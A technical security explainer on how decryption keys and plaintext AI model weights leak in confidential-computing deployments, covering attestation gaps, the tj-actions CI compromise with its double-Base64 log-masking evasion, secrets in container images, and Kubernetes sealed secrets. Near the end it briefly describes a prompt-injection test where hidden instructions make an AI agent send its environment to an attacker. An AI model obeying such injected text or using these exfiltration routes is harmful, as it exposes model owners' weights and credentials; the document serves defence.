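# How decryption keys and plaintext model weights leak through logs, crash dumps and debug access

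## How an encrypted model is unlocked and where plaintext then exists

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner's consent. Owners who deploy a model on machines they do not control, in a public cloud or a customer's data centre, therefore encrypt the weights to protect them in transit and in storage. But the weights normally have to be decrypted before the model can run. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets it aside as too immature for large models. So the key and the readable weights both end up on a machine whose owner should see neither.

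The usual protection is confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. AI workloads most often use a confidential VM, a whole virtual machine run as a TEE with technology such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The system inside the VM is called the guest. The host is the machine outside it, including the hypervisor, the software that starts and schedules virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the processor encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never holds.

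The guest still depends on the host for its disk, network and processor time. Anything the guest writes out, including a log line, passes through this untrusted host, and the TEE no longer protects it once it leaves guest memory. For such data, Asad and colleagues point to ordinary software encryption of the connection or the disk.

These systems are in commercial use. The AI company Cohere runs its Model Vault Encrypted product inside confidential VMs, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. The loss of speed is now small, at about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference on current graphics processors (GPUs), as measured in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

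### The encrypted file and the boot

A model's owner encrypts its files with a weight key, which is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts them. Many owners add a second layer, called envelope encryption, in which a master key inside a key management service encrypts the weight key so that it can also be sent in encrypted form. The owner then uploads the encrypted files to ordinary storage, such as a bucket in Alibaba Cloud's object store in one of that company's worked examples. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for this stored copy than for the running model, and they assume that an attacker may control the bucket. At this stage, the only plaintext weights (parameters in unencrypted, usable form) are those the owner still has from training. For models that need the highest security, the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design includes the option of destroying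 these weights once the encrypted copy exists.

The operator of the machine then starts a confidential VM from an image that the model owner built. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, part of its reference architecture for such deployments, limits the image to the inference server (the program that runs the model), an attestation client, start-up logic, GPU libraries and a few supporting parts, with remote login switched off. During launch, a security processor on an AMD chip computes a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of the VM's initial memory. Changing one byte of the image changes the measurement. In NVIDIA's design, the measured chain extends through the kernel and drivers to the inference server and its policy-relevant configuration.

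The program is now readable in guest memory, but it contains no secrets yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that its image must not contain any, because anyone who obtained the image could take it apart and find a built-in key.

### Attestation and key release

Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware of what software and settings a TEE was started with. The service that checks this evidence and hands out keys is the key broker, and key release is the handing-over of a key once the evidence has met a stated policy. The idea is older than the present generation of AI hardware: Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a common vocabulary for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, list the protection of a machine-learning model among their reference cases. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events:

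1. The verifier, the part of the service that checks evidence, sends the guest a nonce, a random number for one use.
2. The guest collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and binds it to the nonce, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the list of approved hashes. It rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.
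4. The broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, and sends the weight key to the guest over a secure channel.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the last step, in which the guest places a fresh public key in its signed evidence and the key service encrypts the weight key to that public key. The host relays the message but cannot decrypt it.

Inside the guest, the weight key is now in plaintext in process memory, often in more than one process. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this happens in Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs the workloads of Kubernetes (a widely used system for managing programs across a cluster of machines) inside confidential VMs. A component called the Confidential Data Hub receives the key and exposes it in plaintext to the container with the AI program, so two programs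 have handled the key before either decrypts any weights. If the AI program expects the key in a file or an environment variable, the key is exposed there too.

### Decryption, serving and shutdown

Next the guest decrypts the weights. They may go straight into the inference server's memory, but many servers are built to open ordinary files, so a separate tool decrypts the model and presents the result as a directory. Alibaba Cloud's example decrypts and mounts the model this way. Plaintext weights then exist in a file system as well as in process memory. The storage underneath that file system matters a good deal. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* provides a tmpfs, a file system held in memory rather than on disk, for temporary model files. NVIDIA's lifecycle rules also let the guest write weights to its own encrypted storage where policy allows. One serving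 program can keep several plaintext copies at once.

The weights then have to reach the GPU, where they are also in plaintext, because a GPU can process code and data only if they are in plaintext in its own memory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The connection between CPU and GPU is untrusted, so the driver in the guest encrypts the weights again, using a session key it has agreed with the GPU. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can read, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on this path. At that rate, the example model's 140 GB take about 14 seconds to transfer on one link. The weights are then in GPU memory, and the copy in the guest's main memory remains until the program releases it, and perhaps for some time after that.

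While the model serves requests, the guest sends out a stream of text by design, so that operators can tell whether the service is healthy, how much load it carries and why it failed. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* gives the model provider control over which events the program emits and requires it to keep secrets out of debug traces, while the platform operator controls whether anyone collects those events. The provider, which would lose the weights in a leak, therefore has to filter the text before it reaches the operator, which should never see them.

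Most of this should disappear at shutdown. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a step that cleans up the GPU's state before the confidential VM shuts down, and the hardware keys that encrypted VM and GPU memory cease to exist when the VM ends or the GPU resets. NVIDIA's lifecycle rules also require temporary readable files to be removed. These measures assume an orderly shutdown, but a program that crashes may never reach its own clean-up code. Clean-up at shutdown also can't remove log lines that a log collector has already copied elsewhere.

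### What attestation leaves open

A verifier that accepts the evidence has confirmed that genuine hardware, with protection switched on, started software with a known hash. Most deployed systems verify little beyond this. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, the first covering the processor and the second the platform firmware. It finds that basic deployments concentrate on these two levels and cover only the state at launch.

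*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how Linux can extend these checks by hashing files inside the VM as programs access them and recording the hashes in a register that neither guest nor host can rewrite. For Confidential Containers, the verifier checks the hashes of the VM's launch image, the policy that says which containers may run, and the container image named in that policy. Each of these checks still only compares a hash with an expected hash, which Asad and colleagues describe as verifying "identity, not behavior". If an image contains a back door, the hardware will report the image's measurement correctly without revealing the back door.

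An innocent mistake passes in the same way. Suppose a programmer at the model company, while debugging a start-up fault, adds a line that writes the program's whole configuration to the log, and the configuration includes the weight key. The company builds the image, computes its hash and registers that hash as approved. The cloud operator launches the image. The chip measures it, the hash matches, the nonce is fresh, the firmware is current, and the broker releases the key. The program then starts and writes the key to the log, and it will do so again at every restart until someone notices. Every check worked correctly, because the machine is running precisely the software that the owner approved. File hashing during operation would not catch the mistake either, because the program on disk is the expected one.

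Attestation protects the owner against other people's software but does little about faults in the owner's own. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code and application logging of payloads among the things its design does not protect against.

The obvious remedy is to inspect the program before approving its hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code and confirm that the binary matches it, preferably by rebuilding it and getting the same result. That is harder when the code is proprietary. Imamura proposes running automated audits, such as static analysis or fuzzing, inside a separate TEE, which then signs a statement linking the audit's verdict to the hash of the source. A second TEE links that source to the binary. A broker could in principle require a clean result from a tool that looks for secrets in log statements. But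 a verdict covers one audit under one configuration, and the developer can choose which verdicts to show, so the broker's policy would have to name the required audit in advance. A source code audit also reveals little about whether the operating system will save a crashed program's memory to disk. None of these checks help if the operator can start the VM in debug mode, which lets someone outside a TEE inspect its memory or state.

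### One log line against 140 gigabytes

A leak can expose the weights or the key that decrypts them, and the key is far smaller. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes. Printed in hexadecimal, as such values often are, it takes 64 characters and fits easily in one log line. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 GB, more than four billion times as much. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second network link takes nearly 19 minutes. Unlike a log line, a transfer of that size can show up in traffic statistics or set off a disk-space alarm.

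A 256-bit key written in hexadecimal is hard to recognize in a log because it looks like a SHA-256 hash. Both have 64 characters, and container systems routinely print such hashes to identify images. A filter that flagged every string of this form would produce too many false alarms, so a search for leaked keys has to match the actual key or rely on the words around it.

Using a leaked weight key also leaves no trace in the key broker's records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every request to decrypt the weights, and they count it as an advantage of a key service that opening the model requires authorisation rather than knowledge of the key. A leaked key defeats both safeguards, because whoever has it can decrypt the files on their own hardware without attestation or a request to the broker.

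The key also opens every copy of the encrypted file, whether in the bucket, a backup or a cache on another server, because the encryption is tied to the file and not to the machine. Changing the key protects only files that the owner encrypts from then on. Old copies still open with the old key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may steal encrypted weights and store them until they find a way to decrypt them. They also advise against protecting too many copies with one key. Encrypting each customer's file with a separate key has limited benefit, because every file contains the same model and a thief needs only one key and its matching file to get it.

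A leaked key is useless without the encrypted file, so how serious the leak is depends on whether the person who reads it can also get the file.

### Who might read a leak

The design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is meant to shut out support staff and anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre. Several of these people work close to logs, disks and dumps as part of their ordinary duties. The table lists the people most likely to read them, what each could plausibly see, and whether they would also have the encrypted file.

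| Possible reader | Where a leak would reach them | Encrypted file at hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Console output, virtual disks, memory that the guest shares with the host | Usually, if the same company runs the storage |
| Cluster administrator | Container logs and the management interface of the cluster | Often, through the cluster's storage access |
| Log vendor (a company that collects and indexes logs for others) | Every line forwarded to its service, for as long as it keeps them | Rarely |
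| Support engineer | Crash dumps and diagnostic files attached to a fault report | Sometimes |
| Next tenant on the same hardware | GPU memory or disk space that nobody cleared | Not needed if the remains are plaintext weights |

A key in a vendor's log index can leak even if everyone with authorized access is honest, because anyone who breaks into the vendor could find it there until the retention period ends. The risk is greatest with a cloud operator, since one company may store the encrypted model, run the machine and collect the logs. If a single log line contains the key, that company can decrypt the model file it already holds.

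## The tj-actions compromise: keys in build logs, source repositories and container images

A weight key can leak before any confidential VM starts, while the software that will run inside it is being built. Most companies use a continuous integration (CI) service for this, which compiles, tests and packages a program whenever a developer changes its source code. Build jobs need credentials, for example to fetch private code or upload the result. They also need the weight key if they encrypt the model or run a test that loads the encrypted file. Build machines are usually ordinary servers, and attestation happens only when the finished image starts.

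In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that lists the files a code change touches, and used it to copy credentials from build jobs into their logs. The tool is a GitHub Action, a ready-made build step that developers share through the code-hosting service GitHub. More than 23,000 repositories (project files with their full history) used it, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), which reported the attack on the day it happened. The vulnerability's identifier is CVE-2025-30066.

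### How the attacker altered a trusted build step

A project calls an Action by naming its repository and a version, usually a tag such as v35. The tag points to a commit, which is a saved state of the code. Anyone with write access to the Action's repository can move the tag to a different commit. A project can instead name the commit by its full hash (SHA), which nobody can redirect.

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, written by Gil, Hahami and colleagues for the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructs how the attacker moved through other open-source projects, from one personal access token to the next. A personal access token works like a password and gives whoever holds it the owner's rights on GitHub.

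1. In November 2024 a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java code, put a personal token into a build job to get around a technical problem. On December 6 the attacker proposed a code change that this job ran automatically, with access to its secrets, and so obtained the token.
2. On March 11, 2025, the attacker used the token to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later the account added a build job that collected all the repository's secrets. One of them was the token of a developer who also maintained reviewdog, a code review tool.
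3. With that token the attacker pointed a version tag of reviewdog's set-up Action at malicious code. A build job belonging to tj-actions/changed-files used the set-up Action indirectly, through another tj-actions tool, and leaked a token with write access to changed-files.
4. On March 14 the attacker added malicious code to changed-files and moved its version tags to the new commit.

Esler (2025) told a security mailing list, in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, that the final step took place at 16:57:45 UTC and affected all 361 tagged versions. A project that had used the same old version for years therefore ran the attacker's code at its next build, although its own files had not changed. The attacker had disguised the commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and added it to one of the bot's genuine proposals, which tj-actions had set to merge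 automatically.

The first known target was agentkit, a framework from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for AI agents that act on blockchains. The attacker obtained a token with write access to agentkit less than two hours before the mass attack. Coinbase removed the affected build job after a security report and told Gil and colleagues that the attack had done no damage. Gil and colleagues could not establish why the attacker moved from a targeted theft to a noisy, indiscriminate campaign.

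### From the runner's memory to the log

Each build job runs on a machine called a runner, where a process holds the job's secrets in plaintext so it can pass them to the steps that need them. The altered Action downloaded a program that searched this process's memory for entries marked as secret, encoded them and printed the result. Build logs record whatever a step prints, so the attacker did not need a server to receive the stolen data.

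The steps of a job share a machine, so a tool that lists changed files can run on the same machine as a cloud password it does not need. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that a single compromised Action "would have access to all secrets configured on your repository". An earlier edition of GitHub's guidance is more precise, saying that the runner clears from memory any secrets the job's instructions do not mention, but that a determined attacker can harvest the rest. By that account, this memory search would not have found a key for decrypting model weights if the key was used only in a separate job.

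GitHub tries to keep secrets out of logs by having the runner compare the output with the secrets it has been given and blank out any matches. According to the earlier guidance, the runner looks for the exact value and for common encodings such as Base64, which writes arbitrary data in 64 ordinary characters. The malicious program applied Base64 twice, so the log contained neither the secret nor its usual Base64 form, and the runner did not mask it. Anyone who knew about the attack could reverse both encodings in seconds.

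Masking can also fail without an attacker. If a team registers the Base64 version of a weight key as a secret and a library prints the hexadecimal version in an error message, a search for the registered value misses it. GitHub advises teams to register every transformed version separately. It also warns against storing a secret inside a larger block of structured data, because masking then matches only the whole block. Masking doesn't cover a key generated during the build until a script registers it. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs*, the documentation of a competing CI product, calls masking "a secondary, best-effort defense against accidental disclosure".

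Even without an outsider's involvement, a build can also save credentials in its artifacts, the files it keeps for later download. Log masking does not clean these files. Palo Alto Networks' *ArtiPACKED* describes a code checker called super-linter whose optional log file recorded the build's environment variables, including access tokens. Projects often uploaded this file as an artifact to help with debugging. The security company Praetorian found a token in a debugging artifact from CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding vulnerabilities.

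Anyone with read access to a repository can open its build logs, as GitHub's *Viewing workflow run history* explains. That means everyone for a public project and usually all the developers for a private one, few of whom would have any reason to hold a weight key. GitHub keeps logs for 90 days by default. At SpotBugs the attacker had encrypted the stolen secrets so that nobody else could read them, but the secrets stolen in the changed-files attack were readable by any visitor who recognized what the odd block of text in the log was.

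### How many repositories leaked secrets

Far fewer repositories leaked secrets than used the Action. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs identified 5,416 repositories that referred to the Action, of which 614 ran it during the attack and 218 printed secrets. Some of the 614 printed none because they had named a fixed commit, and others because they ran the Action before the attacker moved the tags. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's security advisory, describes all 23,000 repositories that used the Action as affected.

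GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection software, searched about 14,000 repositories whose build instructions had mentioned the Action in the previous six months. It found 1,104 build runs during the attack, 276 of them with signs of exploitation, and recovered 603 secrets from the logs. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job. The other 137 included Amazon cloud keys, personal access tokens and credentials for Docker Hub, the main public registry (a server that stores container images). The true total was probably higher, because the owners of 256 runs had already deleted their logs and GitGuardian could read only public ones.

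GitGuardian also tested whether the credentials still worked, could confirm only 1% as valid, and credits the affected projects with a prompt clean-up. Most of the secrets were temporary tokens that would have expired anyway, so the 1% figure is weaker evidence of a prompt clean-up than it seems. One percent of 603 is about six credentials, or roughly one in 23 of the longer-lived ones. The test also can't show whether anyone used a credential before its owner cancelled it. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*, written within days of the attack, reported no evidence that anyone had collected the leaked data.

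Projects had to search their own logs to find out which secrets had leaked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) told them to check every use of the Action between March 12 and midday on March 15, and to replace any secret they found. Replacing a cloud password stops the leaked one from working, but a leaked weight key can still decrypt old copies of the model after it has been replaced.

### Keys in source history

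A build log is deleted after its retention period, but a key in the source code can last as long as the project because Git, the version control system that GitHub is built on, stores every commit. If a developer commits a settings file containing the weight decryption key and deletes the file the next day, the key remains in the earlier commit and in every copy of the repository made since. The project can rewrite its own history to remove the commit, but this doesn't remove it from those copies.

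The tj-actions attacker prepared malicious code in a fork, a personal copy of reviewdog's repository, under an account that later vanished from GitHub. When Gil and colleagues investigated the attack, they could still open the commits through the original repository, because GitHub links a repository and its forks in one network. Other commits they looked for were gone. An employee who pushes a key to a personal fork and then deletes the fork therefore can't assume that the key has disappeared, although finding the commit requires knowing its hash.

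Mistakes of this kind are common. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Meli and colleagues that found secrets in about 3.5% of 4 million GitHub repositories. It also cites research showing that deleting a leaked secret does not help.

### Keys in container images

A container image packages a program with all the files it needs, and Confidential Containers runs it inside the VM. Docker, the best-known tool for building images, follows a list of commands called a Dockerfile. Each command that changes files produces a layer, which records those changes. The registry stores the layers, and a machine that downloads the image receives all of them and stacks them into one file system.

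A key can enter the image in several ways. The simplest is a command that copies the whole project folder, including a settings file the developer forgot. Another is a build argument, a value the developer passes to the build, such as the password for a private download. If a command uses the argument, Docker can record its value in the image's build history, which anyone with the image can read, even if no file in the image contains the value. Environment variables set in the Dockerfile are stored in the image's configuration, a small file that an attacker can download without the rest of the image.

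Deleting the key later in the build does not remove it from the image. Suppose one command copies the key into the image, the next uses it to test the model, and a last one deletes it. The deletion adds a layer with a marker that hides the file, but the layer from the copy command still contains the key. A developer will not find the file in the running container, but someone who unpacks the image's layers will. The key stays out of the layers if a single command fetches, uses and deletes it before Docker takes the snapshot. Docker can also make the key available to one command through a temporary mount, which keeps it out of the layers unless the command copies it elsewhere.

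Attestation does not detect a key stored in a container image, because the approved hash covers the whole image, including the key. Delivering keys to running containers is a separate problem, which depends on what a Kubernetes administrator can see.

In 2022, Dahlmanns and colleagues collected 337,171 container images to measure how often they contain secrets. The images came from Docker Hub and from 8,076 private registries that anyone on the internet could read. The researchers searched 1.6 million layers, including archives inside them, for text patterns typical of private keys and of access credentials for about 30 online services. Most raw matches were useless. The most common was an example key from Amazon's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times. After filtering, 52,107 private keys and 3,158 service credentials remained, in 8.5% of the images. The rate was 9.0% on Docker Hub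 and 6.3% in the private registries.

Most of the service credentials were in files copied into the images. Private keys more often came from commands run during the build, and 30% of them came from layers that installed a remote login server, which generates a key automatically. Everyone who uses such an image gets the same key, whereas installing the server on a physical machine creates a new one.

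The researchers could not confirm that the cloud service credentials worked, because trying someone else's password would have been unethical. They could check the private keys without logging in anywhere, by comparing them with an existing database of internet scans. In October 2022, 740 of the keys were in use on 275,269 servers.

The scan would almost certainly have missed a weight key. Its patterns relied on recognizable features, such as the header line of a private key file or the fixed prefix of a cloud credential, and a symmetric key has neither. The team discarded patterns that accepted any string of the right length after a service's name, because those also matched ordinary hashes. An owner who knows the key can search for it more reliably by giving the scanner a hash of it. The scanner can then hash every key-length string in the image and compare the results with the stored hash,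 without having the key itself.

### Which remedies protect a weight key

Temporary credentials limited the damage from the tj-actions attack. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, points out in Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* that an attacker has to use such a token while the build is still running. The attacker could have paused the build to allow this, but Plate's team saw no sign of it. Long-lived tokens did much more harm. The one stolen from SpotBugs in December 2024 still worked three months later, and the rest of the attack depended on it.

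GitHub recommends OpenID Connect for access to cloud services. The build proves which project and job it belongs to, and the cloud provider issues a token that soon expires. A malicious step inside a genuine job can also request that token, so expiry shortens the attack but doesn't prevent it. If a build uses a five-minute token to fetch a weight key and then prints the key, the key still works after the token expires, because no server has to approve its use.

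Pinning, which means naming each Action by its commit hash, would have protected projects from the moved tags, but it was not common practice. In GitGuardian's data, only 30% of the changes to build instructions that mentioned changed-files used a fixed commit. *Pin GitHub Actions*, a website that tracks the practice, examined the 10,000 most popular repositories in June 2025, three months after the attack, and found that just 3% of those using Actions had pinned all of them. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to make builds that use unpinned Actions fail (GitHub, 2025). GitHub has also been introducing releases whose tags nobody can move.

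Pinning has limits. The changed-files project was itself compromised through a tool that called reviewdog's set-up step by a movable tag, and pinning that tool would not have pinned the call inside it. Projects also have to update their pinned hashes periodically, and a bot that does so automatically can bring in a malicious commit, much as automatic merging did here. Monitoring the build's network traffic provides a useful second defence. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, caught the attack because the Action contacted an unexpected address. But the secrets themselves left through the log, so monitoring might have missed a malicious program already contained in the Action.

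The strongest protection for a weight key is to keep it out of the build entirely. The build can test its decryption code with a dummy model and a dummy key. The owner encrypts the real weights on a separate machine that runs no third-party build steps, and sends the key from there to the key management service. After that, only the key broker releases the key, and only to a guest that has passed attestation. An attacker who copied the build runner's entire memory would get any credentials it held, but not the weight key.

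The build is still a target because it produces the program that will later receive the key. An attacker who controls a build step can add code that sends the key out once the guest has it. If the build job can also approve the new image's hash, the broker will release the key to the attacker's program. The owner therefore has to deny the build job that permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer rebuilding the image on a second, independent system and comparing the hashes before approval, which would expose a change made on only one of the systems.

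## Confidential Containers: what a Kubernetes administrator can pass in and read out

Even if the owner keeps the weight key out of the build, the running program still needs it, and on a Kubernetes cluster someone else often administers the machines the program runs on. NVIDIA describes a typical case in which a model provider installs proprietary weights in a customer's data centre and wants to hide them from the customer's administrators. Those administrators still start and stop the workload, edit its settings and deal with its faults.

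Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. A text file called the manifest lists a pod's images, commands, settings and storage. The control plane, the servers that manage the cluster, saves the manifest's contents in a database and assigns the pod to a machine. In an ordinary cluster, the containers run directly on that machine's operating system. Confidential Containers builds on another open-source project, Kata Containers, which gives each pod its own virtual machine, in this case a confidential VM. Kata's shim runs on the host, and its agent runs in the guest. The shim turns each Kubernetes operation, such as creating a container or reading its output, into a request that the agent carries out.

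CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes the control plane as untrusted in this design, so every request to the agent comes from a party the model owner wants to exclude. Memory encryption does not help if the agent returns the contents of memory on request, so the agent needs rules about which requests to accept. Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* describes the threat as "potentially buggy or malicious API calls" from outside the guest.

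### Keys in manifests, ConfigMaps and Secrets

A Kubernetes manifest can give a program a short value, such as a key, in several ways. It can set an environment variable, which is named text that a process receives when it starts, or pass the value as a command-line argument. It can also refer to a ConfigMap, a separate object for settings, or to a Secret, a similar object that can have tighter access rules.

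Environment variables, command arguments, ConfigMaps and ordinary Kubernetes Secrets all leave a key readable by the cluster's administrator. A variable or argument written into the manifest appears in plaintext in the file, its source repository and the control plane's database. A ConfigMap or Secret moves the value to another record in the same database. Kubernetes only encodes a Secret's value in Base64 and by default stores it unencrypted. An operator can encrypt the database, which protects the data if a disk is stolen, but the control plane still decrypts the value for anyone with permission to read it. The value then passes through the host in plaintext on its way to the guest. A weight key in an ordinary Secret is therefore exposed before the confidential VM attests to the key broker.

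A key can also end up in the manifest in encoded form. The owner of a confidential pod attaches configuration called init-data, which holds the address of the key broker and the rules for the Kata agent. The manifest contains init-data as compressed, Base64-encoded text that anyone can decode, although *Chapter 3. Configure*, from Red Hat's manual for its Kubernetes product OpenShift, presents it as a way to supply a pod with "sensitive or workload-specific data". Attestation protects init-data against changes but doesn't stop anyone from reading it, so it is a safe place for a certificate but not for a weight key. The agent's rules can contain a second copy of a key, because they list the commands and environment variables the owner expects for each container.

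NVIDIA warns that administrators can also manipulate environment variables and ConfigMaps from the cluster unless the owner seals them. If a program prints its whole configuration, including the key, at the "debug" log level, an administrator can expose the key by changing only the variable that sets the log level. Auditors of WhatsApp's Private Processing found a related weakness in how the service accepted environment variables.

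Contrast, a confidential-container product from Edgeless Systems, checks some of these inputs. According to the company's *Security Considerations*, the arguments of a verified container match the owner's definition exactly, and every environment variable comes from that definition, the container image or a settings file. Contrast cannot check the contents of ConfigMaps and Secrets, because they may not exist yet when the owner generates the rules. The company advises developers to mount such data as files and inspect it carefully before use.

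Inside the guest, Linux shows a process's arguments and environment through /proc, a directory of information about running processes. On a standard system, any process in the container can read another's arguments, but reading its environment requires the same user account or higher privileges. A child process inherits its parent's environment unless the programmer prevents it, so a helper program that the inference server starts to check disk space may also receive the weight key. Process listings usually include arguments, and many crash reporters include the environment.

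### How a sealed secret works

Confidential Containers offers sealed secrets so that the manifest and the cluster's database never contain a usable key. They look like ordinary Kubernetes Secrets to the control plane, but only the guest can open them. The process has six steps:

1. The model owner stores the real key in the key broker, which this project calls Trustee, under a path that works like a file name.
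2. A helper tool turns the path into a line of encoded text, the sealed secret.
3. The owner or administrator saves this text as an ordinary Kubernetes Secret, and the manifest refers to it.
4. Kubernetes passes the text to the guest through the host, as it would any other value.
5. The Confidential Data Hub, the guest component that handles keys, recognises the format and requests the real key. Trustee first checks the guest's attestation evidence. By default, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains, it refuses a client that has presented no valid evidence.
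6. The guest replaces the text with the real key and gives it to the program as an environment variable or a file.

A sealed secret that contains only a path is called a vault secret. Confidential Containers also supports envelope secrets, which contain the encrypted key itself and rely on a key management service to decrypt it. In both cases, an administrator who reads the cluster's database learns that a key exists, and perhaps its name, but not its value. The program needs no changes because, according to Confidential DevHub's *Attestation*, the guest's own components contact Trustee and fetch the value at start-up.

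An administrator can still delete or replace the sealed secret. NVIDIA's architecture supports signed sealed secrets, which let the guest reject a secret the owner did not produce.

### The opened key in an environment variable

Sealing protects the key only until step six. After that, a key in an environment variable is as exposed inside the guest as one that came in plaintext from the manifest. It appears in /proc, child processes inherit it, and any routine that prints the environment prints the key. Deleting the variable usually doesn't remove it from /proc, because Linux reads from the memory where the environment was stored when the process started.

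Confidential Containers' *Sealed Secrets* demonstrates sealed secrets with a pod whose only command is meant to print the unsealed value. This is a sensible test with a dummy secret, but if the secret were a real key, the same command would send it to the host through the container's output.

Red Hat's manual contains a more realistic example, a pod with an encrypted disk. A helper container receives the disk's passphrase from a sealed secret as an environment variable and keeps running as long as the pod does. The pod's containers share one list of processes, and the application's container runs with full privileges. The application reaches the decrypted disk through the helper's entry in /proc. Linux applies the same permission check to this access as to reading the file that lists the helper's environment variables, so an application that can use the disk can also read the passphrase.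 In an inference server set up this way, a flaw in the model-serving code would expose the passphrase as well as the files on the disk.

Programs that run AI agents have an extra reason to avoid such variables, because outsiders can influence what the agent does. Red Hat (2026) tested a case in which hidden instructions cause an agent to send its own environment to an attacker's server. A network filter that allowed only approved addresses blocked the connection. But the filter covers only the network, so if the agent printed its environment instead, the secrets would leave through the container's log.

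A file is somewhat safer than a variable. Child processes do not automatically receive its contents, ordinary file permissions apply, and the program can delete it after reading the key. The program can also request the key from the Data Hub when it needs it, without using a variable or file, although other processes in the pod may be able to make the same request. Neither a file nor a direct request protects the key if an administrator can open a shell in the container.

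### What exec, attach, logs and copy do

Kubernetes administrators routinely look inside running containers. The table shows how four common operations work under Kata and which requests the agent must accept for each.

| Operation | What happens | Requests to the Kata agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exec | A new process, often a shell, starts inside a running container | ExecProcessRequest, with ReadStreamRequest for its output and WriteStreamRequest for typed input |
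| Attach | The administrator connects to the input and output of the program already running | ReadStreamRequest and WriteStreamRequest |
| Logs | The host collects everything the program prints and saves it to a file, which the administrator reads | ReadStreamRequest |
| Copy | Kubernetes starts an archiving program in the container and sends files through its input or output | The same requests as exec |

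The host collects a container's output continuously, even if no one requests the logs, so a key printed at start-up reaches the host's disk within moments. Refusing ReadStreamRequest afterwards stops new lines from reaching the host but leaves the key on disk.

The host uses another agent request, CopyFileRequest, to place files in the guest, such as the contents of a ConfigMap. This request is unrelated to the copy operation in the table.

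### The agent policy and its place in attestation

The agent policy is a set of rules inside the guest that determines which of these requests the agent carries out. It is written in Rego, a language for access rules. When a request arrives, the agent passes the details to a policy engine, which looks for rules with that request's name. According to Kata Containers' *Kata Agent Policy*, the agent carries out the request if any matching rule returns true. Otherwise the policy's default value for that request applies, and if there is no default, the agent rejects the request.

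The policy reaches the guest through the manifest and the host, so an administrator could replace a strict policy with a permissive one. Attestation has to reveal the change. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes how:

1. The host computes a hash of the init-data, which includes the policy, and gives it to the processor when it starts the confidential VM.
2. The processor stores the hash in a field that neither side can change later, called HOSTDATA on AMD's SEV-SNP and MR_CONFIG_ID on Intel's TDX.
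3. The guest hashes the init-data it received and compares the result with the field. If they differ, the pod does not start.
4. Trustee receives the hash in the signed evidence, and the rules for releasing a key can require particular init-data.

The first three steps stop an administrator from presenting one policy to the hardware and another to the guest, but not from giving both the same permissive policy. In that case the hashes match, the pod starts, and the evidence accurately records the permissive policy. Only a requirement in the fourth step, which the owner has to write, keeps the key from this pod.

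Confidential Containers' *Policies* distinguishes the agent policy from Trustee's resource policy, which decides which workloads receive which secrets. A strict agent policy is of little use if the resource policy accepts any genuine confidential VM, an easy mistake to make because many different pods start from the same generic guest image. *Confidential Containers and the Pitfalls of Runtime Attestation*, a conference talk on this design, describes "Evidence Factory" attacks, in which an attacker who gains higher privileges in a guest misuses evidence that is not specific to one workload.

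### Which requests the defaults allow

An allow-all policy gives the cluster's administrator access to almost everything inside the guest. They can open a shell in the inference server's container, read a key from its environment and copy out the decrypted weights. In Red Hat's procedure for testing attestation, the user opens a shell in the pod and fetches a test value from the Data Hub at a local address. An administrator with the same shell could request the weight key instead of searching for it, and Trustee would receive valid evidence from an approved guest.

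According to Kata's guide, its standard build leaves out the policy check, and a build that includes the check starts with a policy that allows every request. These defaults are reasonable for Kata's original purpose of protecting the host from the container, but wrong when the guest needs protection from the host.

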